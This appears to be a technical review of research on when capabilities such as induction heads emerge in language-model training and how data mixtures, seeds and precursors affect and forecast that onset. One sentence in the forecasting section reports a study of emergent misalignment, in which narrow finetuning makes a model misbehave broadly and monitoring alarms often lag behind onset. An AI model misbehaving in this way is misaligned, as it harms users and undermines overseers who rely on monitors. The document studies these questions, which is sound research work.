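For a head that copies the earlier continuation to form, reliability must be 16% when the frequency of recurrence is 90%, 37% when it is 10%, and 89% when it is 1%. Frequent recurrence cannot fully compensate for low reliability, because the copied continuation is then usually wrong.

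The boundary does not carry over directly to natural text. In 64-token passages of the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, frequency averages 17% and reliability 7%. The formula predicts that heads would need a reliability of about 30%, yet they formed in models trained on such passages. A likely explanation is that repetition is uneven in natural text, whereas the artificial sequences applied the same repetition rates to every token. A name or technical term recurs with the same neighbours, while the neighbours of common words vary, so induction can improve prediction substantially in a few passages even when the average is low.

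Other properties of the data also mattered near the boundary. In other artificial languages with a frequency of 10% and a reliability of 30%, heads formed only when word frequencies were as unequal as in natural language, each word affected the next, and words fell into categories whose members had similar neighbours. When frequency and reliability were both 90%, the categories and the distribution of word frequencies no longer mattered.

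Real corpora differ in repetition too. In sequences of 1,024 tokens, reliability is about 14% in the web text used for the smaller models and 54% in the Pile, the corpus used for Pythia. The law for onset fits both groups without a term for the corpus, but the corpus may still affect timing. All the Pythia models had the same context length and the same batch size, which was larger than in any other run, so the fitted exponents could have absorbed an effect of the corpus.

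### Earlier onset and final loss

An earlier onset did not reliably lead to a better model. As batch size increased, the final validation loss fell until a batch size of 64, then rose. The loss also fell and then rose as context length increased from 64 to 4,096 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues tested every model on 64-token passages so that none had more context to work with.

The fixed budget of a billion tokens probably explains much of the rise. With 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens per batch, the whole run has only about 1,900 updates, and the heads appear after about 810 of them. Because these runs varied the batch size and context length but not the data, they do not show whether a mixture that makes the heads appear earlier improves the final model.

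At the longest contexts, onset may start to come later again. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that this is because the right token becomes harder to find among so many others, the same effect that lengthens the plateau in the waiting-time model of Zucchet and colleagues. In natural text, a longer context also provides more repeated pairs and more tokens per update, and these benefits seem to outweigh this difficulty until they level off.

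### Ten runs on the same corpus

Judging whether a new mixture has moved an onset requires knowing how much the onset varies when the mixture stays the same. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine additional training runs for each of five Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten per size. All used the Pile and the same settings. The seed changed both the initial weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into sequences, so comparing the runs cannot separate the effects of these two changes.

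Training was very regular on average, with benchmark accuracy beginning to rise around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, at every model size. Only two of the fifty runs, both with 410 million parameters, ended with clearly unusual accuracy, and both had sudden spikes in training loss. But models with the same accuracy can answer different questions correctly, and the runs agreed much less on individual questions. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, runs of the same size scored about 0.5 from step 10,000 onwards.

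*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* uses the same fifty runs to date the onset of capabilities on individual prompts. In the copying task, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token, which the model has to supply. The researchers counted a capability as present once the right token was the model's top prediction, and dated its onset to the midpoint between the first checkpoint that passed and the one before it.

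Onset varied widely between seeds, and some of the smaller models had not learned to copy by the end of training. All ten models learned to copy at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, and larger models learned earlier on average. The same general trend held for pattern completion and for working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

This effect of model size may not conflict with Aoyama and colleagues' finding of no effect, because the two studies measured different stages of learning. Prefix matching measures when a model first attends to the right place, while the copying test requires the model to give the right token a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary. A small model may start attending correctly as early as a large one but take longer to rank the right token first.

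Onset also differed between prompts for the same task. Only seven of the ten largest models could copy every string in a multi-prompt test. Averaging over many prompts would make onset look more gradual and more consistent across seeds, which helps explain why the benchmark averages were steady despite this variation.

### Moving attention patterns back in time

The researchers then tested whether the models failed before onset because they lacked the right attention patterns. They ran a prompt through the first checkpoint that solved it and recorded each head's attention pattern. They imposed these patterns on the previous checkpoint, one head at a time, and selected the 16 heads that most increased the probability of the right token. Imposing the 16 patterns together recovered most of the increase between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one of these heads attended to the previous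 token and another to the token to be copied.

The earlier model therefore already had most of the other machinery it needed. The measured recovery is probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the heads and tested them on the same prompt. But the heads were not specific to one string. In the largest models, the heads selected for different strings overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 5% expected by chance.

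Training experiments on an artificial task give stronger evidence that attention causes the delay. Models had to predict the next state of a row of cells, where each new cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous state. With 512 cells, models made no progress in 10,000 steps. Biasing the attention scores towards the correct cells shortened the plateau to about 100 steps.

These results don't show how the mixture affects onset, since every Pythia run used the same corpus, the Pile. The paper contains one hint that the mixture matters. In a separate test of training on synthetic data before natural text, no model had learned to copy after 5,000 steps, including the controls trained only on a different web corpus. The researchers suspect the change of corpus caused this, but they did not train matching models on the Pile.

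### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* measures how the mixture changes the chance that a run succeeds. The researchers took Qwen2.5, a pretrained language model with 500 million parameters, and randomly reset its last attention layer and its output layer. They then trained it further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture.

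With 5% exam questions in the mixture, most runs ended near 0% accuracy because the models did not answer in the required format. With 10%, the runs split into two groups, one near 0% and the other at or above the 25% expected from guessing. With more than 20%, all 80 runs scored around or above 25%. The two groups at 10% also appeared in the loss on the answers, so the scoring rule did not cause the split. The training loss varied smoothly between runs and did not show the split.

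A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently reached the upper group when exam questions made up 10% of the training mixture. Someone who trained only one model of each size could conclude that the ability requires 1.5 billion parameters, although some of the smaller models had it too. The ability is modest, since it consists mainly of relearning an answer format the original model could already use.

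The same researchers varied the share of sentences that favour the hierarchical grammar rule, using the question task of Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis. With 10% such sentences, some of the 80 seeds scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. A larger share raised the chance of learning the hierarchical rule, but even at 100% some models learned the linear rule.

Both experiments measure the final outcome, so a modest shift in onset can look like a large change in whether the capability can form at all. If onset is equally likely at any point between steps 60,000 and 180,000, and training ends at step 143,000, as it does for Pythia, about 69% of runs acquire the capability. If a new mixture makes every onset 20% earlier, the range becomes 48,000 to 144,000, and about 99% of runs acquire it.

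### The order in which skills appear

The training mixture might also change the order in which skills emerge. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 91 simple tasks, such as copying, forming plurals, translating a word and multi-step arithmetic. Some tasks combine others, such as translating a word and then capitalizing it. The models came from four families with different training corpora and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens apart and dated each skill to the first checkpoint with at least 80% accuracy.

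They then ranked the tasks by onset within each model and compared the rankings across 45 pairs of models. The rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.93, with an average of 0.81. Copying emerged early in every model, followed by changes of case, then word forms, then translation, with harder and combined tasks mostly last. A combined task usually emerged no earlier than its parts, but in 22 of 76 cases it emerged before at least one of them.

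The most relevant pair is Amber and Crystal, two 7-billion-parameter models from the same developer. Amber's corpus is mainly natural language, while Crystal's leans towards code. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.87, compared with 0.72 between the 1-billion-parameter and 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models. In this comparison, a large change in the mixture changed the order less than a large change in model size did.

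Rank correlation does not measure absolute timing, however. If Crystal had needed three times as many tokens as Amber to acquire each skill, the correlation would still be perfect. The order can also survive a delay in a single skill. If copying appears at 20 billion tokens and translation at 200 billion, a mixture could delay copying fivefold without changing which comes first. A stable order therefore suggests that composition does not easily move one skill past another, but it is little evidence of how far composition can move each skill.

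Some of the agreement also comes from the method. Liu and colleagues tied all tasks that a model never learned for last place in its ranking, so tasks too hard for both models raise the correlation. The average correlation fell to about 0.5 when onset meant reaching a fraction of each model's own best score, which can be a different level of skill in each model.

In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) compared models' word probabilities with those from simple counts in the training corpus. Early in training, the models' predictions were closest to the overall frequency of each word. They then came to resemble predictions from counts that include the preceding word, then the preceding two, and so on up to four. The researchers found the same order on both the Pile and another web corpus, in models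 from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and in two non-transformer architectures.

Models probably learn the statistics of single words before those of longer sequences because any ordinary corpus contains far more examples of a typical word than of a typical five-word sequence. Two broad English corpora could differ in many ways and still share this property. The finding therefore supports a stable order for statistics of increasing length, but it is weak evidence that changing the mixture cannot reorder skills whose frequencies vary more between corpora.

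### Why natural text seems less sensitive to composition

The controlled experiments often varied the share of relevant examples from almost none of the data to nearly all of it. The studies of natural text covered a much narrower range, and some could not have detected a moderate shift in onset.

| Study | Difference in the training text | Criterion for onset | Distance between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
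| Aoyama and colleagues, repetition series | Share of passages with a repeated pair | First bend in prefix matching | 10 million tokens between 10 and 100 million |
| *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* | Shuffling and packing only | Right token is the top prediction on one prompt | About 2 billion tokens after step 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | Different broad corpora | 80% accuracy on a task | About 20 billion tokens |

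In all the natural corpora that Aoyama and colleagues examined, between 46% and 67% of the tokens in a 1,024-token sequence repeat an earlier token. If heads need only a certain amount of repetition, all of these corpora may have more than enough, and adding more would have little effect on timing. Similarly, in Liao and Liang's results on retrieval, onset hardly moved once documents had 12 copies of a value.

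The spacing between checkpoints also limits which capabilities a study can compare. For Pythia's batch size and context length, the law of Aoyama and colleagues predicts the first sign of induction heads at about 820 million tokens, or step 390. Pythia has saved checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, so this onset can be located only to within a factor of two. If checkpoints are 20 billion tokens apart, induction heads have already formed by the first measurement, and a mixture that doubled the number of tokens before their onset would not change the measured order in which skills emerge.

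Detecting a shift in onset would take repeated runs as well as closer checkpoints, because onset also varies between seeds. If its standard deviation between seeds is 16%, the highest value in Aoyama and colleagues' repeated runs, detecting a 20% shift at a 5% significance level and 80% power takes about ten runs of each mixture. Capabilities whose onset varies as widely as that of copying in the smaller Pythia models would need many more.

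## Forecasting onset when the data can change

The law that Aoyama and colleagues fitted predicts onset from batch size and context length alone, so it cannot rank runs that differ only in seed or training data. Measurements taken during a run allow a more specific forecast, because some components of a network, called precursors, form before the capability that needs them. But precursors also depend on the data, so a new mixture can produce the precursor without the capability.

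### What counts as a forecast

In Howe's definition, a forecaster reads the measurements from a run as they arrive and may raise one alarm, with a predicted time of onset and an interval that has a stated chance of containing the true time. Howe scores the lead, which is the number of steps from alarm to onset, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of runs with an alarm among those that never acquire the capability.

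Without a false-alarm rate, a rule that always raised the alarm at step 1,000 would look excellent, because its alarm would precede onset in every successful run. Runs that ended too early are a poor test of false alarms, because the capability might have emerged soon after the alarm if training had continued. Howe therefore counts false alarms on blocked networks, which have either a single layer or no repetition in their data.

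### A precursor of induction

Howe's precursor is the previous-token head, the earlier of the two heads in an induction circuit. The warning is triggered when a first-layer head's average attention to the preceding token reaches 0.10. Among the 30 networks that differed only in seed, the order in which they reached this threshold almost matched the order in which they acquired induction, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning came 975 steps before onset, about 15% of the time to onset.

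A rule based on training loss ranked the networks equally well, at 0.977. Howe chose the rule's threshold with knowledge of the outcomes, yet its median lead was only 50 steps. In the worst case its alarm came 25 steps after onset, so it detected a drop that was already under way. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) reports a similar result for emergent misalignment, in which further training on narrow data makes a model misbehave broadly. In the 24 runs with both an alarm and an onset of misbehaviour, the alarm came before onset in four, at the same step in 16 and after it in four.

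The precursor has a limited advantage over a constant guess. The 30 onsets spanned only 1,750 steps, so always guessing the midpoint would have been off by at most 875 steps. The precursor reduces the largest error to about 150 steps, but only after 85% of the wait for onset has passed.

Howe used half the seeds to set an interval 300 steps wide, then tested it on the other half. For the blind tests, Howe published the complete rule before training the new networks.

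| Test | What changed | Onsets inside the interval | False alarms where induction could not form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out seeds | Nothing else | 15 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| First blind test | Wider network, less repetition | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Second blind test | New artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |

The blind tests show that the rule still worked when the data changed somewhat. But both languages had the same basic structure, in which the next token depends only on the current one unless a sequence repeats.

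### When the data reward the precursor for its own sake

Howe had expected more false alarms. Ten of the blocked networks trained on the original language with all repetition removed, and Howe predicted that they would form previous-token heads anyway. They did not, because in that language the previous token adds no useful information to the current token. The clean record was therefore partly due to the language.

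Howe then built a trap language in which the next token's probabilities depend on both the current token and the previous one. A previous-token head therefore lowers the loss even if nothing repeats. In all ten runs where induction could not form, the alarm went off between steps 650 and 4,400.

To fix the rule, Howe also required an early behavioural sign at the same evaluation, namely a small advantage in predicting repeated sequences. This sign was unreliable alone because it appeared too early in two of the ten runs that acquired induction. Together, the two signs gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and ranked the ten successful runs perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps.

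The signals seem to have switched roles. In the original language, early behaviour was almost uncorrelated with onset time (−0.03), and the precursor predicted it. In the trap language, the previous-token head forms early for unrelated reasons, so the behavioural sign probably determines when the combined alarm goes off. A change in the data can therefore change which measurement is informative, as well as the threshold it needs.

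Natural text is probably closer to the trap language, since the previous word nearly always helps to predict the next one. The public models Howe examined are consistent with this. In a Pythia model at 1.07 billion tokens, the previous-token score had already reached 0.37, while the advantage on repeated sequences was only 0.02 nats. Induction was present at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion tokens. In OLMo-2, the precursor was present without induction at 1 billion tokens, and the next checkpoint Howe tested was at 21 billion. These results confirm that the precursor comes first, but not that it gives a useful date for the onset of induction. The false-alarm rate for these models is also unknown, because nobody trained versions in which induction could not form.

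### From a fixed lead to a proportional one

The original rule predicted onset a fixed 975 steps after the alarm. It failed when Howe changed the pace of training. Halving the learning rate made the gap between alarm and onset 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. With either change, the rule would have predicted onset more than 1,200 steps too early.

Across 80 runs, whose onset times varied threefold, the alarm came at a fairly stable fraction of the time to onset. The median was 84%, and the full range was 74% to 90%. This gives the rule

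onset ≈ 1.19 × time of alarm

with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm. Howe found the pattern after the fact, then tested it blind at a new learning rate, where all five onsets fell inside the interval.

The proportional rule is more robust than the fixed rule, so it is better when the pace may change, but it is less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts onset at about step 6,550, with an interval from 6,105 to 7,480. That interval is 1,375 steps wide, compared with 300 for the fixed rule, and nearly as wide as the 1,750-step range of all 30 original onsets. The fixed rule is therefore better while the training setup stays the same.

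Howe does not know why the fraction is stable. Anything that slows both heads equally, as a lower learning rate might, would preserve it. A mixture that speeds up only the previous-token head should change it, and the trap language does this. The 80 runs include the trap language only with the combined alarm, so the constant fraction depends on choosing an alarm that suits the data.

Howe met the same difficulty in earlier experiments on grokking, or delayed generalization. A forecaster that combined several signals gave a median lead time of 10,400 steps on image classification. It failed when Howe intervened on the size of the weights, because the intervention disturbed the signals that kept false alarms low. A simpler probe of what the network had learned kept its lead time but was more prone to false alarms on other data.

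All the tests on language models cover a single capability whose mechanism is known, and most use two-layer networks trained on artificial languages. For most capabilities, researchers would have to find a precursor before they could forecast onset.

### Forecasting from models that still fail

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that needs no precursor. It uses models that all score near chance on a task to predict the pretraining loss a model must reach before it scores above chance. A developer can convert that loss into compute or model size.

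Finetuning, which means further training on examples of the task, makes the ability visible in weaker models. Snell and colleagues finetuned many checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a family of open language models. When they plotted accuracy against pretraining loss, it stayed flat and then rose from a clear bend, with or without finetuning. Finetuning moved the bend to a higher loss, and more examples moved it further. They describe accuracy as

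accuracy = B + A · max(E − L, 0)

where L is the pretraining loss, B the level before the bend, A the slope after it and E the loss at the bend. The bend depends on the number of finetuning examples D:

E(D) = k · (ln D)^α + C

They fit all the constants together, then extrapolate to the few examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.70. The bend is then at a loss of 2.13 with 5,000 examples and 2.01 with 500, so a developer whose best model has a loss of 1.9 can see both. Extrapolating to five examples puts the bend at 1.78, so models should start to succeed from a prompt alone once their loss falls to that level.

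Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints with 3 billion parameters and checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true bend. To measure how far ahead the method works, they left out the better checkpoints and divided the compute of the first model to show the ability by the compute of the best model used in the forecast.

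| Task | Furthest successful forecast |
|---|---|
| MMLU, a multiple-choice exam | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 3.9 times |
| CoLA, judging grammar | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA, everyday reasoning | 1.9 times |

On GSM8K, one of the intermediate forecasts failed although an earlier one had succeeded. The researchers also tried APPS, a set of hard programming problems on which every Llama 2 model was near chance. They predicted that success would begin about 0.15 nats beyond the 70-billion-parameter model, at roughly 325 billion parameters, but had no larger model to test this. Their conversion from nats to parameters suggests that 0.1 nats, their limit for a successful forecast, can correspond to an almost threefold difference in model size.

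### Comparing two corpora

OpenLLaMA has two versions that differ only in their training corpora, which let Snell and colleagues test the method on a change of data. They compared the versions by their loss on held-out text from C4, a public web corpus. They fitted a separate law to the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints of each version and correctly predicted that the second version would exceed chance on MMLU at a higher C4 loss. They took this as a sign that the second corpus was better.

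A single comparison is weak evidence, since a random guess would get the order right half the time. Measuring onset by C4 loss is also a problem when the corpora differ. Suppose both versions acquire an ability after 500 billion tokens, but the second corpus contains less text like C4. The second version will have a higher C4 loss at that point, so it will appear to acquire the ability earlier, although the token counts are equal.

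*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that changing the validation text can reverse which of two training corpora seems to improve a model faster. It also finds predictable scaling in only 39% of the cases from an earlier study. According to *LLMs on the Line* (2025), the relationship between training loss and loss on other tests depends mainly on the pretraining data, and hardly at all on model size, context length or optimizer settings. A loss threshold that holds across model sizes can therefore still move when the corpus changes.

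In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) use loss to compare models only while the data stay fixed, and leave predictions about new data as an unsolved problem. They also found that no scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of training settings per model size, while 256 combinations gave an accurate one. Researchers who train each mixture with a single learning rate could therefore mistake bad tuning for bad data.

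A newer method uses worked solutions instead of general text. In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) measure how well a model predicts each token of a solution written by an expert or a stronger model. A model that cannot solve a problem may still rank the next step of the solution highly. Using very small models, they correctly ordered more than 85% of the pairs among 25 corpora, with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of the 1-billion-parameter target. They selected the best of 80 measures after seeing the results, so a measure chosen in advance might do less well.

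Patel and colleagues also forecast the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model at 1.4 million steps from checkpoints up to step 80,000. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from loss and 5.5 for one from compute, although their method was the most accurate on only five of ten tasks. They forecast final performance, not onset. Like Snell and colleagues, they train new models on every corpus they compare, so neither method transfers a forecast from one corpus to another.

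### Predictable and memoryless waits

Chance variation in onset also limits how narrow a forecast can be. Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, trained small transformers on sequences in which some tokens are the sum of the K tokens before them, modulo 64, with 60 seeds per setting. When the task was easy, the networks took almost the same time to learn it, with a standard deviation of 7% of the mean. When it was hard, the wait beyond a minimum time was close to memoryless, meaning that a network's chance of learning the task in the next hundred steps barely depended on how long it had already trained.

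If onset has the same chance of happening at every step until it occurs, and the average wait is 1,000 steps, the wait is under about 50 steps in 5% of runs and over 3,000 in another 5%. Onset varied far less in Howe's networks. Their range of onsets implies a standard deviation of roughly 7% of the mean, like Dong's easy settings, and the time from alarm to onset varied only from 825 to 1,125 steps. Howe's narrow intervals are therefore untested on capabilities that depend on a rare chance event.

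Dong's hard settings contain a shortcut. When two neighbouring positions both hold the sum of the previous K tokens, the second sum equals twice the first minus the token K + 1 places before the second. With K = 3 and the tokens 5, 9 and 2, the first sum is 16 and the second is 9 + 2 + 16 = 27. The shortcut gives the same answer, 2 × 16 − 5 = 27, from only two tokens, however large K is. Networks learned sums of four tokens faster than sums of three, in 1,175 steps instead of 1,738, which hinted at the shortcut.

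Dong then tested the networks where the preceding token was not a sum, so that the shortcut gave the wrong answer. Networks trained with K = 2 had learned the real sum. With K = 3 they got 6% of these positions right, and with K = 4 only 1.5%, about the level of guessing. Dong had estimated from the times for K = 2 and K = 3 that each additional token multiplies the learning time by about 5.8, but withdrew the estimate because the two times were for different solutions.

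The paper does not apply the correction consistently. The withdrawn value still appears in the derivation, a figure caption and a later argument about bottlenecks. The memoryless waits also come from the K = 3 settings, so they show how long networks take to learn the shortcut, not the intended solution. Dong keeps them only as evidence about timing, which is reasonable.

Dong's forecasts for public models should also be compared with a stronger baseline. In five Pythia models, induction heads formed at about 1.24 times the step at which previous-token heads formed. The same ratio predicted onset in six other models with a median error of 5%. But five of these six differed from the standard Pythia models only in being trained on a deduplicated version of the same corpus, and Howe found that induction appeared at the same token count in every Pythia model examined. Guessing that count for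 each model might have worked nearly as well. The ratio was also almost identical in OLMo-1B, which has a different architecture and corpus. This is better evidence for the forecasts, but it comes from a single model.

These forecasts conflict less with research that treats emergence as unpredictable than Dong implies by presenting them as a counterexample. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* shows that the timing of onset varies with the seed, but a precursor that varied in the same way could still indicate when onset will occur. *Phase Transitions in Attention* predicts how much data is needed to learn a copying pattern, and its experimental results closely matched the prediction.

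### The same share in a different mixture

Dong's most useful result for mixtures comes from another task, designed to have no shortcut. Dong varied the task's share of the data and what made up the rest. When the rest was random tokens, cutting the share to an eighth did not change the time to onset. Random tokens contain nothing to learn, and the optimizer, AdamW, rescales the weaker signal. When the rest was a single copying skill, which the network learned quickly, halving the share made the time to onset only about 1.2 times as long.

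The effect was much larger when the rest of the mixture contained 24 different copying skills, which was more skills than the network had heads. In that case, halving the task's share made the wait about 1.5 times as long at high shares and over three times as long at low ones. At a share of 0.5%, some networks learned the task within 7,000 steps and others took more than 80,000. One learned it and then lost it, and another had not learned it after 200,000 steps.

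A forecast that uses only the task's mixture weight would miss these differences. When the task's share is near the lowest workable level, even a correct forecast of the average would be misleading, because few runs finish near that average.

### Retesting after a change of mixture

A forecaster fitted on one mixture needs new tests when the mixture changes, including tests on data chosen to trigger false alarms. For induction, such data should reward attention to the previous token but contain too few repeated pairs for the circuit to form. Natural text can meet both conditions, as in Aoyama and colleagues' run where only 30% of passages had repeated pairs and the circuit failed to form. It would be useful to check that Howe's combined alarm gives no false alarm in runs like that one.

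The number of test runs limits what a result without errors can show. With no false alarms in ten runs, the true rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 5% takes 59 runs without a false alarm. The test also needs runs in which the capability emerges, because a rule that never raises an alarm would have no false alarms either. If all ten onsets fall inside the predicted interval, its true coverage could still be as low as 74%.

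Training dozens of blocked copies of a large model would cost too much, so a developer would have to run these tests on small models. Howe suggests building a library of blocked runs for this purpose, but there is no evidence yet on whether a false-alarm rate measured in small models holds in large ones.

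## Controlling onset by ordering, adding or removing data

A developer who knows which examples a capability depends on can show them earlier, train the model on other data first to prepare it, or leave them out. Such changes can have large effects in narrow settings. Singh and colleagues kept in-context learning from fading by putting the query's exact image in the prompt, and Gu and colleagues got a model to learn far more biographies by removing nearly half of the biographies from its training data. In models trained on natural text, adding or reordering data has so far only modestly changed when capabilities emerge. Removing data has a larger effect, but further training can reverse at least part of it.

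### Choosing examples for a circuit

In *What Should Data Teach?*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to make an induction circuit form sooner by changing only the order of the training data. They call the circuit's three steps binding (recording the previous token), matching (finding the relevant earlier position) and transport (copying the answer to the output).

The researchers chose examples using mechanistic data attribution, an existing method that estimates how strongly each training text contributes to a chosen component of a network. They applied it to a separate 350-million-parameter model, using checkpoints from when binding and matching were forming. They ranked each candidate text against others in its domain, giving it one percentile for binding and one for matching. They selected the first set of texts by the lower of the two percentiles, so a text at the 80th percentile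 for both ranked above one at the 95th for binding and the 60th for matching. They selected the second set by the matching percentile alone.

The main model had 1.5 billion parameters. Its first 1.2 billion training tokens came from the selected texts, 40% from the first set and then 60% from the second. Training then continued in ordinary order to 100 billion tokens. A control run used the same texts, with the selected ones at other positions and the share of each domain matched throughout. If the control run spread the selected texts evenly, they made up only about 14 million of its first 1.2 billion tokens, roughly one-eightieth as many as in the main run.

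When Chen and colleagues scored texts for matching with a checkpoint from the end of the smaller model's training, about half of the selected texts differed from those chosen with a checkpoint from when the circuit was forming. After 1.2 billion tokens, the model trained on texts chosen during formation had 2.6% lower perplexity (e raised to the average loss) than the model trained on texts chosen at the end. The texts that most affect a working circuit are apparently not always the ones that help to build it, though this comparison used only one run for each choice of checkpoint.

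### How much earlier, and what remains

The best evidence on timing comes from 272 passages of natural text that the control model handled badly after 300 million tokens. The table shows the number of circuit failures, where the context clearly contained the answer but the model could not retrieve it, and the number of passages where the model's top prediction was correct.

| Training tokens | Circuit failures, ordinary order | Circuit failures, selected texts first | Solved, ordinary order | Solved, selected texts first |
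|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 37 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 billion | 9 | 1 | 7 | 20 |
| 1.2 billion | 0 | 0 | 66 | 94 |
| 100 billion | 2 | 0 | 103 | 109 |

The reordered model was behind at first, ahead after 0.6 billion tokens of training, and level on circuit failures by 1.2 billion. Onset therefore moved by a few hundred million tokens at most. This shift is small given the large difference in early exposure, probably because ordinary text already contains plenty of repetition.

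At 100 billion tokens, the reordered model still had a slightly lower perplexity than the control, 12.503 compared with 12.558. The difference is 0.4%, or about 0.004 nats per token. The reordered run passed the control's final perplexity after 82 billion tokens, 18% fewer than the control used. However, the control's perplexity fell by only 0.4% between 82 and 100 billion tokens, so even a tiny improvement at that stage corresponds to many tokens of training.

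There was only one run of each kind at this length, so chance could explain part of the gap. In three pairs of shorter runs with different initial weights, the perplexity gain at 3 billion tokens was 1.0%, 1.3% and 1.6%. All three pairs showed a gain, but the spread between them is larger than the whole gain at 100 billion tokens.

The order of the selected texts had a smaller effect. In a model with 160 million parameters, placing the joint texts before the matching texts gave a perplexity of 7.669 after 2.5 billion tokens. Interleaving them gave 7.687, and the reverse order gave 7.702. On web text, however, placing the joint texts first was slightly worse than either alternative.

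### Replacing one stage at a time

Chen and colleagues also tested whether early circuit training helps a model with what it learns later. They gave a 350-million-parameter model three stages of training:

1. 3 billion tokens of pretraining, with the selected texts first;
2. 50 million tokens of training that included questions and answers about a set of facts;
3. 100 million tokens that included instructions on whether to trust a passage or the model's own knowledge when the two disagree.

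The test used 640 second-stage facts that did not appear in the third stage's instructions. To get a pair of questions right, the model had to prefer the passage's answer under one instruction and the remembered answer under the other. In the control runs, the researchers replaced parts of this sequence. With "unpaired" instructions, each third-stage fact appeared with only one of the two instructions.

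| Training | Average loss on the answers | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Complete sequence | 2.970 | 5.3% |
| Ordinary order in pretraining | 3.050 | 3.4% |
| Other facts in the second stage | 3.245 | 1.4% |
| Unpaired instructions in the third stage | 3.019 | 3.2% |
| Ordinary continuation | 3.870 | 1.0% |

The complete sequence did best, but the skill hardly formed in any run. Choosing at random between the two answers would get 25% of pairs right, but the models scored far lower because they usually preferred the same answer under both instructions.

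The comparison of the two pretraining orders has a further problem. The paper reports each model's loss to six decimal places on three tests at three points in training. In all nine pairs of losses, the last three digits match, as in 3.050034 and 2.970034. Separately trained models would almost never produce this pattern, so the apparent benefit of early circuit training in this experiment should count for little until the researchers explain the figures or someone repeats it.

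### Synthetic data before text

Another way to prepare a model is pre-pretraining, which means training it on artificial sequences before any natural text. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* tests this in an appendix, using two kinds of data from earlier work by Hu and colleagues and by Lee and colleagues. One is a formal language of brackets in which every opening bracket must be closed. The other consists of records of neural cellular automata, in which a small network repeatedly updates cells based on the states of their neighbours. In the earlier work, both kinds of data lowered the loss on later text.

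The researchers trained models with 160 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text, using four seeds. Some models first trained on 33 million tokens of brackets, which works out to about as many tokens as 16 steps of training on text. Others first trained on 164 million tokens from the automata, or about 78 steps' worth. During the text stage, they tested for capabilities every ten steps, so they could date onset much more precisely than Pythia's saved checkpoints allow.

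In-context repetition, in which a model completes a word that appeared earlier in the prompt, emerged sooner in models trained first on either kind of synthetic data, even when the synthetic tokens were included in the token count. Pattern completion, such as continuing a numbered list, did not consistently emerge earlier. In one seed, the ability to work out which of two people a sentence refers to emerged after the automata stage, but not within 5,000 steps after the bracket stage or without a synthetic stage.

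The researchers warn that four seeds are too few for firm conclusions. A synthetic stage with no effect would still come out ahead in all four seeds one time in 16.

The mechanism is also uncertain. Predicting brackets or automata requires a model to attend to particular earlier tokens, so these data may train attention patterns that the model can reuse for repetition. Testing this would require another group of models pre-pretrained on equally long sequences without such structure. That control matters because Liu, Goel and colleagues sped up learning even with randomly labelled examples.

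### Early exposure to specialised text

Developers can also mix specialised text into pretraining instead of saving all of it for finetuning. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* reports the largest saving in pretraining tokens for music notation, where a model with early mixing needed about 114 billion tokens to match a standard model trained on 200 billion, a factor of 1.75. The factor was 1.56 for mathematical proofs and 1.40 for chemistry.

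These factors compare finished models, because every model was finetuned on the specialised text before the test. They do not show when either model first became able to continue a piece of music or follow a proof.

The same experiments give more direct evidence about how much of an ability survives later training. Early mixing hardly changed the loss on general text during pretraining, but the models then forgot less of their general knowledge during finetuning. The researchers attribute this to the models starting finetuning with a lower loss on the specialised text, and so needing less adjustment. Reintroducing general text during finetuning, a common remedy for forgetting, did not remove the advantage of early mixing.

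*Mix Early, Forget Less* reports that including a few per cent of capability-relevant data in pretraining makes the capability more resistant to forgetting. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar benefit in models with 135 million parameters, across four training pipelines. The size of the benefit probably depends on the later training, since *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) notes that some studies of continued pretraining found substantial forgetting and others found that earlier knowledge survived well.

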